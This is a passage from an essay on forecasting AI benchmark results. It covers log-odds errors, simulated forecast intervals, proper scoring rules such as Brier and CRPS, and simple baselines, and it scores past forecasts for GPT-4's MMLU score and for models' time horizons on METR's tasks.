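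Both calculations are right. They differ because a relative error depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers, a problem that log-odds avoid. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Counting wrong answers instead only changes the sign of the log-odds.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual | Size of the error |
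|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 79.4% | 86.4% | 8.1% too low |
| Wrong answers | 20.6% | 13.6% | 51% too high |
| Log-odds of a right answer | 1.35 | 1.85 | 0.50 too low |

An error of 0.50 in log-odds means the predicted odds were too low by a factor of 1.65. With the original 78.9%, the error is 0.53 and the factor is 1.7. A miss of 7.5 points around a score of 50% would be only 0.30 in log-odds, which supports the reader's point that errors near the ceiling matter more than the percentages suggest.

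Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores that any model would reach by the end of 2025. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The second miss is nearly twice as large in points, but the two misses are about the same size in log-odds, 0.55 and 0.57.

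How much each measure matters depends on what the forecast is for. A company that has to check every wrong answer by hand will care about the number of mistakes, while points may be enough for someone ranking models on a leaderboard. We can also judge McAleese's forecast by the change he was trying to predict. He expected GPT-4 to beat the existing record by 3.7 points, and it did so by 11.2.

### From one number to a distribution

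Readers can't judge from a single-number forecast how surprising the 86.4% result was. McAleese calculated a distribution for compute but used only its middle value in the next step. The leaked compute was at about the 95th percentile of that distribution, which is unusually high but plausible.

A forecaster can keep the uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation many times with different inputs:

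1. Pick one reading of each ambiguous statement, in proportion to its probability.
2. Pick a number of chips, a training time and a utilization from their ranges, and calculate training compute.
3. Divide the compute between parameters and tokens so that the two still multiply to the right total.
4. Calculate the new model's loss and the earlier models' losses with the same constants.
5. Fit the score curve to a random resample of the earlier models, find the predicted score, and add a random error as large as the usual distance between a model and the curve.
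6. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results. The middle value is the median, and the values 5% from each end give a 90% interval.

Each repetition has to keep the same values throughout. Some inputs depend on each other. A developer with more chips may finish training sooner, so picking the number of chips and the training time independently could make the range of compute too wide.

An approximate version for GPT-4 doesn't need a computer. Putting McAleese's range of compute through the formula and his straight line, with parameters and tokens growing together, gives a median of 80.9% and a 90% interval from 73% to 87%. GPT-4's actual score is just inside that interval. He could have published the interval in February 2023 with the numbers he already had.

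But this interval assumes that the line is exactly right. GPT-3 is 8.7 points below the line and Gopher is 5.6 points above it. The forecast also lies beyond all five models, where a small error in the slope has a larger effect. The standard formula for a new point on a fitted line puts the standard error at about 8.2 points, compared with about 4.4 points from compute. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

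√(8.2² + 4.4²) ≈ 9.3 points

Adding and subtracting errors in percentage points can produce scores above 100%. Using log-odds instead avoids that and gives a 90% interval of about 61% to 92%, with the median still at 80.9%. The actual score is near the 75th percentile. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the line is fitted to only five models.

The curve contributes much more uncertainty than compute does. If McAleese had known exactly how much compute OpenAI used, the combined error would have fallen only from 9.3 to 8.2 points, although the center of the forecast would have moved a good deal. To narrow the interval much further, he would have needed more models on the curve, preferably OpenAI models.

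METR used a similar method in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It repeatedly resampled its data on models' time horizons, meaning the length of software task at which a model fails half the time. From each resample it estimated the current model's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models, then extended the trend. It estimated the current model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and the 97.5th percentile for April 2026 at 13 hours 25 minutes. METR reported the high end instead of the median because it wanted a cautious upper bound for judging safety. It also warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend, which the resampling can't account for because every resample continues the same kind of growth.

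### Scoring a probability

Scoring probability forecasts by their distance from the outcome can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a model will pass some mark, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while exaggerating to 100% lowers it to 0.30.

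Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper because it squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. In the same example, a forecaster who believes 70% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.21, while saying 100% still has an expected penalty of 0.30. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily, and a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty.

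For example, Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy*, a small prediction market on the science test GPQA, at one point implied an 86% chance of yes. It resolved yes, so that forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.86)², or about 0.02. If it had resolved no, the score would have been about 0.74.

A forecast of a benchmark score covers many possible values instead of two. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to this case:

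CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the actual score, and F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x. The bracket 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It is measured in points, and lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so McAleese's forecast of 78.9% scores 7.5.

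The distribution from 61% to 92% gets about 3.5. A forecaster who gave only its median, 80.9%, would get 5.5, so stating the uncertainty improves the result by 2 points here. Someone who knew nothing and considered every score from 25% to 100% equally likely would get 13.9. The 3.5 can't be fairly compared with McAleese's result, because the distribution was worked out with knowledge of his mistakes and only forecasts written down beforehand can be compared that way.

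One result also can't show whether a forecaster's intervals have the right width. About 90% of outcomes should fall inside 90% intervals, and checking this takes a few dozen forecasts. Forecasts of several models on the same benchmark may provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. METR notes that errors in its measurements are highly correlated between models, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test.

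### Two baselines to beat

A forecast's score becomes meaningful when compared with the score of a simple method. One such baseline adds a typical gain to the benchmark score of the developer's previous model. The gain can come from the developer's last few releases or, if the change in compute is known, from other models. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the previous model scored 60% and the new one used three times the compute, the baseline forecast is 60 + 12 × log₁₀ 3, or about 66%.

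The benchmarks used to measure the gain have to be chosen without favoring those likely to show large gains. In a comparison of GPT generations, Epoch AI deliberately picked benchmarks on which the earlier version had struggled. That was reasonable for describing progress that people had noticed, but the average gain on such benchmarks would overestimate the gain on one where the old model already did well.

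McAleese would have struggled to use this baseline because, as far as he knew, nobody had published an MMLU score for GPT-3.5 until OpenAI published one alongside GPT-4's. The only OpenAI model in his table was GPT-3, which was nearly three years old.

The other baseline extends the trend over time. Going by the models' release dates, the record on MMLU rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 75.2% for the fine-tuned PaLM in October 2022, or about 1.1 points a month. Extending that trend gives about 80.4% for March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and about 84% for the middle of 2023, when McAleese expected it. Both are closer to GPT-4's score of 86.4% than the forecast he made from chips, parameters and tokens.

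| Forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score | Error in points |
|---|---|
| McAleese's forecast from scale | 7.5 |
| Trend in record scores, actual release date | 6.0 |
| Trend in record scores, middle of 2023 | about 2 |

The trend had an advantage because the fine-tuned PaLM already included some of the benefit of post-training. It also relied on GPT-4 setting a record, a safe assumption in early 2023. A forecast from scale should be most useful when a model might fall behind the leaders, or when its compute has changed by much more or less than usual.

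Baselines also need an upper limit at the highest possible score. In the survey of 2025 forecasts, some people predicted scores above the highest possible average, 1.82, on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit.

### Forecasts of named models since 2025

Some forecasts of particular models receive an official score, though not always for capabilities. In Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), 113 forecasters predicted a release date. The community's final median was 12 August 2025, with a middle range of 3 August to 3 September, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The community's peer score, which compares its accuracy with that of the individual forecasters, was 47.0, where 0 is average. Its baseline score, which compares it with a forecast that spreads probability evenly, was 11.6. Metaculus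 counts accuracy over the whole time a question is open, and this one opened in March 2024, so more than a year of uncertainty lowered the score despite the good final estimate.

For a capability forecast, GPT-5's time horizon on METR's tasks is the best recent case. Besides Wildeford, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had predicted it before the release. Both forecasts can be compared with METR's result of 2 hours 17 minutes, and with a baseline that starts from OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, at about 1 hour 32 minutes, and extends the trend over the less than four months between the two releases:

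| Forecast | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Wildeford's median | 2 h 54 min | 37 min |
| Greenblatt's median | 2 h 45 min | 28 min |
| o3 plus growth that doubles every 7 months | 2 h 13 min | 4 min |
| o3 plus growth that doubles every 4 months | 2 h 55 min | 38 min |

Wildeford's whole distribution, treated as a normal curve, has a CRPS of about 22 minutes, which is better than either median alone. The slower trend scored even better, but nobody knew beforehand which trend would hold. METR's data for 2024 and 2025 favored the faster trend, and Greenblatt expected GPT-5 to fall slightly below that trend.

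Greenblatt had also written beforehand that a horizon above 6 hours would point to unusually fast progress, while a result below the trend would weaken the case for it. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 to about 15%, from about 25% at the beginning of 2025. One reader asked whether this put too much weight on a single model, which OpenAI might have built to be cheap rather than as capable as possible.

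These errors depend on which version of METR's measurement is used. When METR left out seven problematic tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%, to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes, almost exactly what Wildeford had predicted. METR (2026) then expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured earlier models, which put GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes. Wildeford's median was 37 minutes too high by the original measurement and is 40 minutes too low by this one. The o3 baseline would also change, since o3 has to be measured on the same tasks.

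Forecasts for two models released on 5 February 2026 were further off. An analyst asked followers on Twitter to guess METR's results, and their average guesses were 7.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), the first published results were 14.5 and 6.5 hours, so the followers also had the order wrong. A forecast that repeated the predecessor's result would have been almost exactly right for the OpenAI model, since GPT-5.2 had scored 6.6 hours, but badly wrong for Opus.

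The analyst's regression from other benchmark scores predicted a time horizon for Opus well above the crowd's guess. But the analyst suspected that Anthropic had published only its most flattering results, and so lowered the forecast to about 8.7 hours. The suspicion was sensible, but the adjustment made the forecast less accurate.

Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the same kind of regression on 14 reasoning models and predicted about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. By then METR had lowered its figure for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. The regression explained 97.7% of the variation among the 14 models used to fit it, but this doesn't show how large the error would be on a new model. A commenter who converted only Mythos's SWE-bench Verified score got 34.4 hours.

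METR later estimated Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Both predictions are compatible with that estimate, although one is more than twice the other. Unlike a single number near or above that limit, a probability that the horizon would exceed 16 hours could have been scored.

A forecasting questionnaire written before GPT-4.5 existed addressed several of these problems. It asked forecasters for their 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and other tests, and showed the current best score and human results alongside. Forecasts would be compared with the best result from any system built on GPT-4.5 within six months of its release, including any gains from later improvements to the software around the model. If OpenAI never released a model with that name, none of the questions would count.
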